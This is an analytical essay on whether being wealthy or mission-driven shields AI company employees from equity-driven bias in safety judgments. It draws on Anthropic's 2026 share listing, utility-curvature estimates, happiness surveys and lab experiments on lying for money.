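# Does being rich or mission-driven protect AI staff from the bias of owning company shares?

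## What is the claim about rich and committed AI staff?

Companies that build advanced AI systems pay many of their employees partly in equity. This can take the form of shares, options to buy shares at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at a later date. The value of equity rises and falls with that of the company. Equity usually vests over several years, meaning that employees come to own it in stages and forfeit the unvested part if they leave early.

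Some of the same employees make judgments about risk. They test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the company should release it, delay it or stop training. A finding of danger can reduce the company's sales and share price. Governments, customers and the public rely on these judgments and often cannot check them. Employees who own shares therefore have a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest could sway a judgment others rely on. They have this conflict even if they assess every model fairly.

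The concern also applies to shares owned by a spouse. In *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl asked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, about his marriage to the president of a major AI company. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky was among the people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her equity, that the decision was hers, and that the shares carried important voting rights.

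A private interest can distort a judgment in two ways. The first is deliberate misreporting, as when an evaluator thinks a model is dangerous but reports that it is safe. Colleagues can in principle catch this by comparing the report with what the evaluator wrote in private. The second is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence, usually without noticing, so as to reach the conclusion one wants. Suppose a safety test gives an alarming result. The evaluator looks for a fault in the test, finds one (most tests have some fault), fixes it and runs the test again. When a result is reassuring, the evaluator looks less hard for faults. Each step is defensible, and the evaluator sincerely believes the final report, so comparing it with private notes would not reveal the bias.

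Research on stock analysts offers a baseline for how large such distortions can be. When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank, called the underwriter, manages the sale for a fee. The same bank's analysts may later advise investors on whether to buy the shares. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack compared this advice with that of analysts whose banks had no part in the sale. In the first month the rules let them publish, the underwriters' analysts issued about 50% more buy recommendations than the outside analysts did, and the shares they recommended later did worse. Underwriters know their clients' finances unusually well, so honest advice from them should, if anything, have done better. We cannot tell from returns alone whether an analyst lied or had come to believe in the client.

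Research on physicians who take money from drug companies raises the same concern. It is less clear whether that research applies to AI companies, and people who doubt that it does can make two arguments. One is that AI staff are already too rich for more money to sway them. The other is that they took the work for its effect on the world and care about that more than money.

### The argument from wealth

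The first argument, from wealth saturation, has three premises:

1. Further money matters less to a person as that person's wealth grows.
2. AI staff are already rich.
3. Equity biases judgment only through what the money is worth to its holder.

If all three hold, equity should bias AI staff less than the same sum would bias an ordinary analyst or doctor, and perhaps hardly at all.

Economists commonly assume something like the first premise. A million dollars doubles the wealth of a person who has $1 million and adds 1% to the wealth of a person who has $100 million. But this comparison holds the sum fixed, and when a person's fortune is in one company's shares, the sum at stake grows with the fortune. If that company's share price halves, someone with $100 million in shares loses $50 million, while someone with $1 million loses $500,000. Whether the larger loss matters more or less to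 the person who bears it depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows, which the first premise doesn't specify.

The argument depends on the third premise more than it may seem to. A rising share price can please people who will never spend the money, because it is a public measure of how well their work is going and their friends' fortunes depend on it. If equity affects judgment in any of these ways, someone who doesn't care about having more money could still lean toward the conclusion that supports the price. The premise is also easier to accept for deliberate dishonesty than for motivated reasoning. A rich person has little reason to risk their reputation by lying for money, but motivated reasoning can happen without any decision to lie.

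The second premise is the one on which there are numbers, at least for one company.

### How rich the staff are

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold them at $83 each, and they closed the first day at $97.17, Mint reported. At that price the company was worth about $1.76 trillion. By November 28 its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

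No public document lists each employee's holdings, but two private firms have tried to estimate them. Hill runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, and Sacra researches such companies. Reuters compared some of their figures in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The remaining Hill figures come from a CNN report that Mint summarized.

| Firm | People counted | Equity worth at least | Estimated number |
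|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | Employees other than founders | $100 million | 598 |
| Hill | Employees | $10 million | about 2,800 |
| Hill | Employees | $1 million | about 5,100 of 5,300 |
| Sacra | Current and former employees, vested equity only, before tax | $1 million | about 2,800 |

The figure of 2,800 appears twice by coincidence, and one threshold is ten times the other. Both firms used models based on public information, and Reuters could not verify either estimate. Each firm had to make assumptions, such as how much stock people had already sold and how many people had left.

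Vesting probably explains much of the gap between the two counts at $1 million. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four in five had been there for less than 21 months. Many of them can hold grants worth over $1 million on paper while owning only part of the shares outright. According to company disclosures reported by The Business Times, holders of Anthropic stock options had paper gains of $119 billion on September 30. About $73 billion of that had vested through service, and the other $46 billion or so still depended on the holders staying at the company.

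The early hires hold most of the wealth. Options granted through 2023 and still held at the end of that year let Anthropic staff buy shares at an average of 52 cents. For 2024 grants the average was $1.30. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports a New York Times analysis of the prospectus, which found that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vested. Joining early mattered more than seniority. In May 2024 the company advertised a job managing calendars and expense claims, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, and described equity as a major part of the pay. Each of the seven founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion at the listing.

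All of these are values on a particular day. The whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1 trillion less than two weeks later. A stake worth $100 million at the offer price would have fallen to about $67 million, which is still a great fortune.

Nor can staff turn the shares into cash at will. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* set out the main steps for employees other than the founders:

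- On the day of the listing they could sell up to 10% of their shares.
- After the company publishes its annual results, early in 2027, they may sell up to another 35%.
- From then on, most must sell through a 10b5-1 plan, an arrangement under US securities rules in which the seller fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is asking many employees to wait 60.

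The founders must wait longer. They cannot sell most of their stock until the company reports its third-quarter 2027 results or a year has passed since the prospectus, whichever comes first. However, Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* noted that they may transfer up to 29% of it earlier in 2027.

If an employee has $10 million in vested shares and the price doesn't change, they could raise at most $4.5 million before tax in the two sale windows. The remaining $5.5 million would stay exposed to changes in the company's value until a pre-arranged sale. For at least some months, most of the employee's wealth would be in an asset that their own risk judgments could affect.

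Some staff had chances to sell before the listing. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares of current and former employees with at least two years' service, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 it opened a second, much larger sale, which could total $5 billion to $6 billion at a company value of about $350 billion, according to Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*. An early employee who sold the full $2 million in 2025 would keep that money even if the share price later fell. The premise that AI staff are already rich fits that person better than someone who joined in 2026 and whose millions are mostly unvested grants.

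### The argument from mission

The second argument makes no claim about how rich anyone is. It too has three steps:

1. AI staff chose the work for its effects on the world.
2. They weigh those effects above their pay.
3. Their judgments about risk therefore follow the evidence, even where the evidence is bad for the share price.

Anthropic's history gives the first premise some support. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, largely because they thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. They joined when the company had few sales and an uncertain future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it turned down technically gifted candidates who did not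 fit its culture and looked for people "oriented toward the public benefit", as Weinberg quoted him.

Anthropic also asks applicants about money directly. One applicant recalled an interviewer asking how they would feel if the company one day gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. Mills (2026) gathered these accounts in *Scoop*. Two former employees told her that the interviews had not always included the question, although posts on an anonymous workplace site suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025. She also reported, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The interview question is a weak filter because candidates can guess the answer the interviewer hopes for, and some pay thousands of dollars for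 coaching.

Amodei's doubts point to a problem with treating "AI staff" as one group. The premise about motives is most plausible for the few hundred people who joined early, who now hold the largest fortunes. Later hires have smaller stakes and probably more mixed motives. According to Weinberg, the company has sought people with more typical technology backgrounds and business ambitions, and it plans to hire more sales staff.

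Low turnover has been used as evidence of commitment. According to figures from the investment firm SignalFire in TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Amodei said in 2025 that several employees had turned down offers from Meta, and that Meta was trying to buy something that money cannot buy, "alignment with the mission". But Google DeepMind, which has no comparable founding story, kept 78%. Retention figures also don't show whether people stay for the mission or because their shares have yet to vest. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said so few people leave Anthropic because they understood the opportunity they could be giving up, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

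Even if the first two premises are true, the third does not follow from them alone. A person who cares more about the world than about pay still has to decide what is good for the world, and motivated reasoning could bias that decision. An employee may sincerely want AI to be as safe as possible and also find it easy to believe that the best way to achieve this is for their own company to succeed.

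### The exchange under Carlsmith's post

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) discussed all this unusually openly in November 2025, a year before the listing. In it, Carlsmith announced that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He saw a double-digit percentage chance that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's future, and he thought it possible that Anthropic should one day drop out of the race on its own. He wrote that he would try to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave or to see the equity lose its value, though he recognized some risk of distorted incentives.

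A commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. The commenter argued that someone whose job is to evaluate Claude's character should first make sure they won't lose a huge sum if the evaluation suggests that further training or release is unsafe. The commenter said they should ideally sell their shares in other AI companies too, but that this was less pressing because employees have far more influence over the value of their own company.

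Another Anthropic employee then answered on their own behalf. This person held equity, had pledged half of it to charity, and did not think that it affected their decisions much. They gave several reasons:

- The pledge had been an easy decision, and personal wealth had not been a driving factor in it. Decisions that affect Anthropic as a whole involve far more good or harm to the world for each dollar of personal wealth, so wealth should weigh even less there.
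- Money destined for charity is still a source of bias, but their own shares added little to it. Colleagues with similar charitable aims held vastly more equity, so the employee would have wanted the company to prosper anyway.
- When arguing inside the company for things that would cost it money, they did not notice the equity weighing on them, and could not recall ever thinking about it in that setting.
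- A person whom equity really steered would put more effort into reducing their taxes than they did.
- Social and professional surroundings distort people's views far more. Living in Berkeley or San Francisco, they guessed, matters at least ten times as much.

These reasons are more about mission than wealth. The employee had not yet been able to sell any shares and did not claim to be too rich to care. The remark about taxes comes closest to the saturation argument, since it suggests someone who does not pursue every extra dollar. It is also the only reason listed that refers to behavior an outsider could check. Even so, how someone handles taxes is a poor test of motivated reasoning, because tax planning takes deliberate effort and people can lean toward a convenient conclusion without trying.

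Another commenter argued that people are not aware of everything that influences their decisions, so the absence of conscious thoughts about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee agreed that this was a real risk and that outsiders should find it plausible. They said they were biased in many ways, by friends, by a secure and prestigious job, and by the pleasure of being in the know. They remained confident that the value of their equity accounted for only a tiny fraction of their total bias, but accepted that readers were entitled not to believe this.

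That reply does little to settle the disagreement. If motivated reasoning usually goes unnoticed, a biased person and an unbiased one would give the same sincere report, so a reader cannot use it to tell them apart. This does not show that the employee was wrong. Social pressure may well bias staff more than equity does, but the bias from equity could still be large enough to tip a close decision. One participant concluded that staff should refuse the equity and also plan how to resist the views of the people around them.

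Carlsmith himself relied on neither argument. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and most serious for leaders, who have both the most equity and the most influence. He thought equity could bias how people see the evidence and, as a separate and simpler problem, that what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world, even when the shareholder sees clearly. He thought refusing equity would do much to remove both problems, although an employee might still keep quiet to protect a salary.

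He weighed this against the value of the money. He could donate some of it, and he also had personal reasons to want it, including security, freedom to choose later work, help for his family, and perhaps children. He said he gave weight to both kinds of reason. He planned to accept the equity for the time being, assuming he stayed long enough for it to vest, and to reconsider as he learned more about the role. He acknowledged that the conflict would exist in the meantime, since even an unvested grant is a reason to want the company to do well.

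Carlsmith was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. An AI company could pay all its staff in cash, or pay only its safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay equal to their colleagues'. Without such a policy, a safety researcher who turns down equity takes a very large pay cut. He worried that expecting only safety researchers to do this would push people who care about both safety and money toward making AI more capable.

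## Does more money matter less to people who are already rich?

Economists usually describe the value of money to a person with a utility function, a formula that gives each level of wealth a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. The standard one, with W for wealth, is:

u(W) = W^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ln W (the natural logarithm of W) when γ = 1

The curvature, γ (gamma), sets how fast marginal utility, the value of one more dollar, falls as wealth rises. Under this formula, marginal utility at wealth W is W^(−γ). At γ = 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Doubling a person's wealth halves the value of their next dollar at γ = 1, cuts it to a quarter at γ = 2, and cuts it to an eighth at γ = 3. The first premise of the wealth argument is true for any γ above zero.

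### A fixed sum and a share of a fortune

That premise concerns a fixed sum, but the sum at stake in company shares grows with the fortune. We can calculate how much a given percentage fall matters to someone by multiplying the dollars lost, which are proportional to W, by the value of each dollar, which is W^(−γ). The result is proportional to W^(1−γ). In the earlier example, the share price halved for one person with $1 million in shares and another with $100 million. At γ = 1, their losses matter equally. At γ = 0.5, the richer person's loss matters ten times as much as the other's, and at γ = 2, it matters a hundredth as much. So wealth protects people from the bias of owning shares only if γ is well above 1, not just above zero.

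### A worked example

A physician with $2 million who gained $20,000 from a drug company would increase her wealth by 1%. An AI employee with $50 million, 90% of it in company shares, would lose $9 million, or 18% of his wealth, if the share price fell by 20%. A fall of that size is realistic, since Anthropic's value dropped by about 22% between its offering and the following day, according to the economics blog Noahpinion.

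At γ = 1, the physician's gain in utility is ln(2.02/2), or about 0.010. The employee's loss is ln(50/41), or about 0.198, 20 times as large. The table shows the same calculation for other values of γ and for a second employee, who has $500,000 in savings and $5 million in company shares and would lose $1 million.

| Curvature (γ) | Loss to the employee with $50 million, as a multiple of the physician's gain | Loss to the employee with $5.5 million, as a multiple of the physician's gain |
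|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.26 | 9 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 3 |

For the richer employee, the answer depends almost entirely on γ. His stake is far larger than the physician's at γ = 1, about equal to it just below γ = 2, and negligible at γ = 3. The less wealthy employee has more at stake than the physician until γ is a little above 4. She is probably closer to the typical recent hire. Benson, Hill's chief executive, estimated that people hired in 2026 would each hold $10 million to $20 million if Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, so they would hold about half that at $1 trillion, much of it unvested. If wealth protects anyone from bias, it therefore protects early employees much better than recent ones.

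The fraction of a person's wealth held in one company matters at least as much as the size of the fortune. If the employee with $50 million had only 10% of it in company shares, a 20% fall in the share price would cost him $1 million. At γ = 1.26, his stake would drop from about 9 times the physician's to about 0.9 times. If he instead became ten times richer and kept 90% in the company, his stake would fall by less than half, so selling shares would do far more to protect his judgment than getting richer would.

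### What is the value of γ?

I used a γ of 1.26 in the table because it is a prominent published estimate. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used six large surveys of people's income and how happy or satisfied they were, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. After adjusting for age, education, marriage, employment and other factors, they estimated the γ that best fitted the relation between income and reported happiness. The six estimates ran from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). Across that interval, the richer employee's stake is about 6 to 12 times the physician's.

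The surveys agree impressively well, but the method assumes that equal steps on a happiness scale stand for equal steps in utility. If people who are already happy squeeze their answers together near the top, γ will look too high. Layard and colleagues tested for this and found a small effect, which lowered the estimate to 1.24. The method also assumes that income affects happiness and not the reverse. Two of the surveys followed the same people for years, which let the researchers remove the effect of stable personal traits, and the pattern stayed much the same.

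Applying the estimate to AI staff is harder to justify. It is based on income, while the worked example uses wealth. It also excludes the 5% of people whose incomes were furthest above what their circumstances predicted and the 5% whose incomes were furthest below, because those incomes were often temporary or misreported. Even before these exclusions, the surveys included few very rich people. Using 1.26 for someone with $50 million assumes that the curve keeps the same shape far beyond the data.

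Other methods give much less consistent answers. Economists can infer γ from the risks people accept, since someone for whom extra money quickly loses value should pay more to avoid a gamble. Layard and colleagues noted that such estimates range from almost 0 for contestants on a game show to above 10 for buyers of insurance. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, a more recent working paper, found median values from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on the kind of hypothetical choice people were given. Values were highest for choices involving altruism, followed by choices about risk. At 0.6 the richer employee's stake would be about 70 times the physician's, and at 13.2 it would be practically nothing.

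Hammitt (2026) argues that there is no objective way to compare well-being between people, and that every method of estimating how marginal utility changes with income needs strong assumptions. I would therefore treat 1.26 as a reasonable central guess, not a measurement of what motivates AI staff. No one has estimated how fast the pull of money on a person's judgment weakens as they get richer, which is the γ we would most like to know.

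If γ is 1 or less, utility rises without limit as wealth grows, so no fortune can bring complete saturation. If γ is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling. Someone who goes from $2 million to $50 million gains only about 57% of the utility that more money could ever add if γ is 1.26, but 96% if γ is 2, so "too rich to care" is a fair description only in the second case.

### Happiness among high earners and millionaires

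*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000* (Killingsworth, 2021) found that average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply for high earners as for low earners. The formula predicts this at γ = 1, where every doubling of income adds the same amount. Killingsworth had prompted 33,391 employed US adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that moment. A famous earlier result seems to favor saturation instead. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported, from more than 450,000 survey responses, that day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year.

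The two sides then worked together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, to find out why they disagreed. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalyzed the phone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people at each income. Their happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly changed. The researchers suggested that the remaining unhappiness may come from things such as bereavement or depression, which a high income does not relieve. In the middle of the distribution, happiness kept rising steadily with income, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The 2010 survey did not detect these continued increases because most well-off people gave nearly perfect scores, so it could not distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

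All these effects are small. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, and median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. But the relation is weak for ordinary earners too, and we don't usually take that as a reason to ignore their conflicts of interest. It also doesn't affect the worked example, because that compares one person's stake with another's, and the ratio stays the same if money does half as much for everybody.

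The phone study offers little evidence about people as rich as early AI staff. Killingsworth told Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023) that its data were fairly good up to around $500,000 a year. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared the life satisfaction of 33,269 working US adults with that of two wealthy groups from earlier studies. One group was 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans, each worth more than $125 million in the early 1980s. The other was 2,129 millionaires from around the world. Knowledge at Wharton reported that low earners averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale and the wealthy groups close to 6. The wealthy were clearly more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

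This is good evidence that satisfaction doesn't plateau at middle incomes, but weaker evidence about how it changes between $5 million and $50 million. The comparison combines surveys from different decades and countries, and it measures some people by income and others by wealth. Multimillionaires also have so much more money than middle earners that they could be much more satisfied even if each extra dollar adds far less satisfaction as people get richer.

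*The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) compares people within the wealthy group, using two surveys of millionaires in 17 countries. The first survey also had 2,129 respondents and appears to be the sample that Killingsworth reused, so the two papers are not independent evidence. In that survey, people with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than those in the lowest band, $1.5 million to $2.9 million. Those with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, by 0.15 standard deviations. Above $15 million the difference was 0.10 standard deviations and only marginally significant. In the second survey, of 2,026 people with at least $1 million, only those with $10 million or more were happier than the lowest band, by 0.16 standard deviations.

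Average scores in the first survey ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7. Donnelly and colleagues noted that their effects were smaller than those in surveys of the general population, which would fit a γ somewhat above 1. But the small gains they found came at the highest levels of wealth, and they did not find that happiness stopped rising.

The second survey also asked people how much more wealth would make them happier. Among those who had not already given the top score, 37% said that no increase would raise their happiness by one point, 22% said they would need to double their wealth, and 18% said they would need 50% more. The first answer could come from someone who has enough or from someone who thinks money can't help. The answers did not differ by wealth. The richest respondents wanted about the same percentage increases as people with a tenth of their money, as γ = 1 would predict.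 If the richest were saturated, more of them should have said that no increase would help, or asked for a larger multiple. However, the survey offered only percentages as options, and people are often wrong about what would make them happy.

None of these studies shows that money causes the differences. Happier people may earn more, and wealthy people differ from others in many ways. The studies make a complete plateau unlikely at ordinary high incomes. For fortunes of tens of millions, they are consistent with the value of extra money declining either slowly or fairly fast.

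### Why economists measure executives' incentives in percentages

Researchers who study executive pay also have to choose between measuring incentives in dollars and in percentages. An influential 1990 study found that a typical chief executive lost only $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders lost, and interpreted this as evidence that executives had weak incentives. Edmans, Gabaix and Landier argued in *A Multiplicative Model of Optimal CEO Incentives in Market Equilibrium* that this was the wrong measure.

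Their model rests on two assumptions. First, a chief executive's major choices, such as strategy, change the company's value by a percentage, so a bad choice loses more money at a larger company. Second, the private benefits of choosing badly, such as an easier life or a favorite project, are worth a percentage of the executive's pay. People spend more on most things as they get richer, and in the model comfort is one of those things. If pay doubles, it takes twice as much money to persuade the executive to give up the same comfort, so the equity stake must double too.

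The useful measure is therefore how much an executive's wealth changes when the company's value changes by 1%, divided by annual pay. Edmans and colleagues found that this measure did not vary with company size. The change in wealth per dollar change in company value was lower in larger companies, by about as much as the model predicted.

The same reasoning could apply to a clear conscience. An employee who becomes twice as rich may be willing to give up twice as many dollars to keep one. But if the new wealth is in company shares, the amount they could lose has also doubled, so the trade-off is unchanged. This would explain how someone can honestly say they would give up millions for their principles and still be no better protected than when they had thousands. The model is about effort, however, and its percentages are partly an assumption. It does not show that conscience works the same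 way as comfort.

### One employee's influence on the price

The model also includes a case in which equity has almost no effect. A corporate jet costs a fixed number of dollars, which barely moves the share price of a large company, so even an executive paid entirely in shares would hardly notice the loss.

Most decisions by AI staff are probably more like the jet than like the choice of strategy. Suppose the employee with $45 million in shares recommends extra testing that costs a $1 trillion company $100 million. If the company's market value falls by the same amount, he loses about $4,500, or 0.009% of his wealth. At γ = 1, that loss matters about a hundredth as much to him as the physician's stake does to the physician.

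A few judgments could matter far more, such as whether a company can release its most important model, but one employee rarely decides even those. The worked example assumed that the 20% fall was certain. For the richer employee's expected loss to equal the physician's gain, his judgment would have to raise the chance of that fall by about 5 percentage points at γ = 1, or about 11 points at γ = 1.26. Senior leaders and the heads of some safety teams may have that much influence, but most of their colleagues do not.

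I think this is a better reason than wealth to expect equity to have little effect on ordinary staff. It would protect a poor employee with the same proportion of shares just as well. Like the wealth argument, it works best against deliberate misreporting. Someone who will lose $9 million if a model turns out to be dangerous has a reason to hope it is safe, even if nobody will read their report. Hundreds of colleagues have the same reason, so small biases could add up.

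### Paper wealth, richer peers and the fear of an underclass

The worked example treats $45 million in shares as if it were cash, but many employees have had few chances to sell, and some have had none. Until they sell, any plans to buy a house or retire early depend on the share price. A 20% fall may also be too mild a test. If a danger were serious enough to end the company's business, the employee with $50 million would be left with the $5 million he holds elsewhere. That loss would weigh about 230 times as much as the physician's gain at γ = 1, and about 8 times as much at γ = 3. A concentrated fortune offers the least protection when the stock goes to zero, which is the case Anthropic's interviewers have asked applicants about.

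Wealth that exists only on paper can also matter less to its owner. Someone who has never thought of the shares as their own may not feel much when the price drops.

Money may stay important to people at any level of wealth because they compare themselves with others. Easterlin, in *Explaining happiness*, argued that higher income brings no lasting gain in happiness, because people get used to it and make such comparisons. *Income and Well-Being* found that only relative income, meaning income compared with other people's, improved positive emotion. AI staff can compare themselves with very rich people. Benson estimates that people hired in 2024 would each hold $200 million to $300 million at a $2 trillion valuation, more than ten times what 2026 hires would hold.

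But comparing themselves with colleagues gives employees little reason to want a higher share price. When the price rises, everyone's shares rise by the same percentage, and a newcomer is still far behind. Comparing themselves with people outside the company does give them a reason, because an Anthropic employee can gain on friends at OpenAI, or on other people bidding for the same houses in San Francisco, only if Anthropic's shares do well.

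Some people in the industry speak of becoming "post-economic". Noahpinion quotes the word from Sarah Chieng, who applied it to people who join the right company at 22. Others seem to worry that even a large sum may not be enough. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, said in a June 2026 conversation with Qureshi that one of their motives was to secure their own future in case AI creates a "permanent underclass". The idea is that AI may do most paid work, leaving people without capital no way to earn their way up.

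This fear could make money matter a good deal more. The physician in the example has $2 million and perhaps decades of future salary. An AI researcher who expects wages to disappear would need to live on savings for the rest of their life, and may want to provide for children and relatives who couldn't find jobs either. They may also be reluctant to diversify, because shares in an AI company might be among the few assets that gain if AI replaces most workers. Holding the shares is then a kind of insurance, and the people who most fear losing their money would keep much of it in one company.

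The fear of ending up in an underclass should have less force for someone with $50 million, who is safe from poverty in most futures, than for a recent hire whose grant has mostly not vested. The fear could also work against the bias from owning shares, since it gives a person some reason to want AI developed more slowly. Sun also mentioned optimism about AI and a belief that it will be built anyway as motives, but didn't say how many researchers hold each one. Her interviews give reason to doubt that everyone in the industry feels rich, but they don't show how many people the fear affects.

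## Does bias shrink when the money matters less?

Suppose γ is high and the employee with $50 million cares little about another million. This protects his judgment only if the bias from his shares depends on what the money is worth to him, which is the third premise of the wealth argument. Whether that premise is true depends on how the shares affect his judgment, which could be through calculated gain, wishful belief or loyalty.

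Calculated gain is the simplest of these. An employee sees that a favorable report would make him money, and decides that the money is worth the guilt and the risk of exposure. This trade becomes less attractive when money matters less. If his guilt stays the same as he grows richer, a fixed sum should tempt him less, and so should a given percentage rise in the value of his shares if γ is above 1.

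Wishful belief is motivated reasoning that starts from a hope, in this case that a model is safe. Wealth may weaken that hope, but this reduces bias only if people with weaker hopes are less biased. A mild preference might sway a close judgment as much as a strong preference would.

He could be loyal to the company even if he didn't want money. He may feel that he owes something to a company that trusted him and made him rich, or that its critics are attacking people he likes. There is no reason for this feeling to fade as his fortune grows, and it could get stronger because he has more to be grateful for. Cash pay can create the same feeling, and perhaps so can a free lunch, which is one worry about drug companies buying meals for doctors. If he sold all his shares, he would no longer gain from a high share price, but he might feel just as grateful.

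Experiments that vary the size of a payment can test for bias from calculated gain or wishful belief. We can learn little from them about bias from loyalty, since a person can feel loyal to a company without expecting anything more from it.

### Lying for $1 and for $50

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, tested whether people lie more when lying pays more. They recruited 1,200 participants at a university laboratory in San Diego and offered each of them $1, $5, $20 or $50 for reporting a lucky result. In the basic version, participants rolled a die in private and earned the money if they reported a five. In the "mind game", they first thought of a number, then rolled the die, and earned the money if they reported a match. Nobody could find out what number a participant had thought of, whereas someone might conceivably find out what a die had shown.

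In a variant of the die game, participants first spent 15 minutes typing in data without pay, which gave them a grievance. In a variant of the mind game, participants knew that if they reported no match, the money would go to another participant. The table shows the percentage who claimed the money, which would have been about 17% in every group if everyone had been honest.

| Version | $1 | $5 | $20 | $50 |
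|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die game | 25% | 29% | 33% | 23% |
| Die game after unpaid typing | 32% | 32% | 32% | 29% |
| Mind game | 32% | 47% | 41% | 49% |
| Mind game at another person's expense | 28% | 29% | 49% | 49% |

Larger payments made no significant difference in the die games, though people lied more in the mind games as the payment rose. Kajackaite and Gneezy concluded that many people weigh the money against their dislike of lying, but that larger sums also make them more afraid of exposure. When exposure is impossible, that fear no longer offsets the appeal of more money.

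This supports the third premise as far as calculated gain is concerned. It also suggests that such lying is more likely when an evaluator says how worried she feels about a result, because only she knows whether that is true, as in the mind game. A written safety report is more like the die game, since colleagues can compare it with test logs.

However, lying rose much more slowly than the payment. We can estimate how many people without a match lied by assuming that everyone with a real match reported it. In the basic mind game, that share roughly doubled, from about 18% for $1 to about 39% for $50. In the version where the payment came at another person's expense, it nearly tripled, from about 14% to 39%.

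At γ = 2, a given percentage fall in the share price matters one-fiftieth as much to someone with $50 million as to someone with $1 million who holds the same fraction of their wealth in the shares. If their honesty responded to money as the students' did, the richer person would still lie between a third and a half as often as the other person. This is only an illustration, because each cell of the table holds just 75 people and nobody in the experiment was rich. But it shows that wealth could make money matter far less to someone while removing only part of the temptation to lie.

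Most people in the mind games were honest even for $50, although they might have lied for more. When Kajackaite and Gneezy asked more than 100 people at a seminar, all but one said they would lie if the benefit outweighed the downsides.

### What 33 comparisons of reward size found

A much larger body of research gives a less clear answer. *The Truth About Lies*, by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, combined 558 experiments on dishonesty, covering 44,050 choices. In 33 studies, the experimenters randomly assigned people to a higher or lower reward and kept everything else the same.

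Higher rewards increased lying in only one kind of task, the sender–receiver game. In this game, one participant knows which of two options pays the other more and sends them a message about it. The sender earns more if the receiver believes a false message. Higher rewards made no detectable difference when people reported their own coin flips, die rolls or puzzle scores. Gerlach and colleagues also measured how much each study raised the reward, both in dollars and as a multiple of the lower reward. Studies with bigger raises did not find larger increases in lying on either measure.

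The contrast with the mind game may come from how they grouped the tasks. They counted Kajackaite and Gneezy's experiments as coin-flip tasks, since each had only two outcomes that mattered. This group therefore mixes tasks where people might fear exposure with tasks where they can't be exposed. If money matters only when exposure is impossible, averaging both kinds of task could hide its effect.

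Of these tasks, the sender–receiver game is the most like a safety evaluation, because someone with private information advises a person who relies on that advice and can be harmed by a lie. Across studies, Gerlach and colleagues found that each extra dollar for the sender was associated with about one percentage point more false messages, and each extra dollar lost by the receiver with about one percentage point fewer. So people seem to weigh the harm as well as the gain. An evaluator who believed that a model could kill people would have a very strong reason not to lie about it, whatever her shares were worth. But wishful thinking could keep her from recognizing the danger in the first place.

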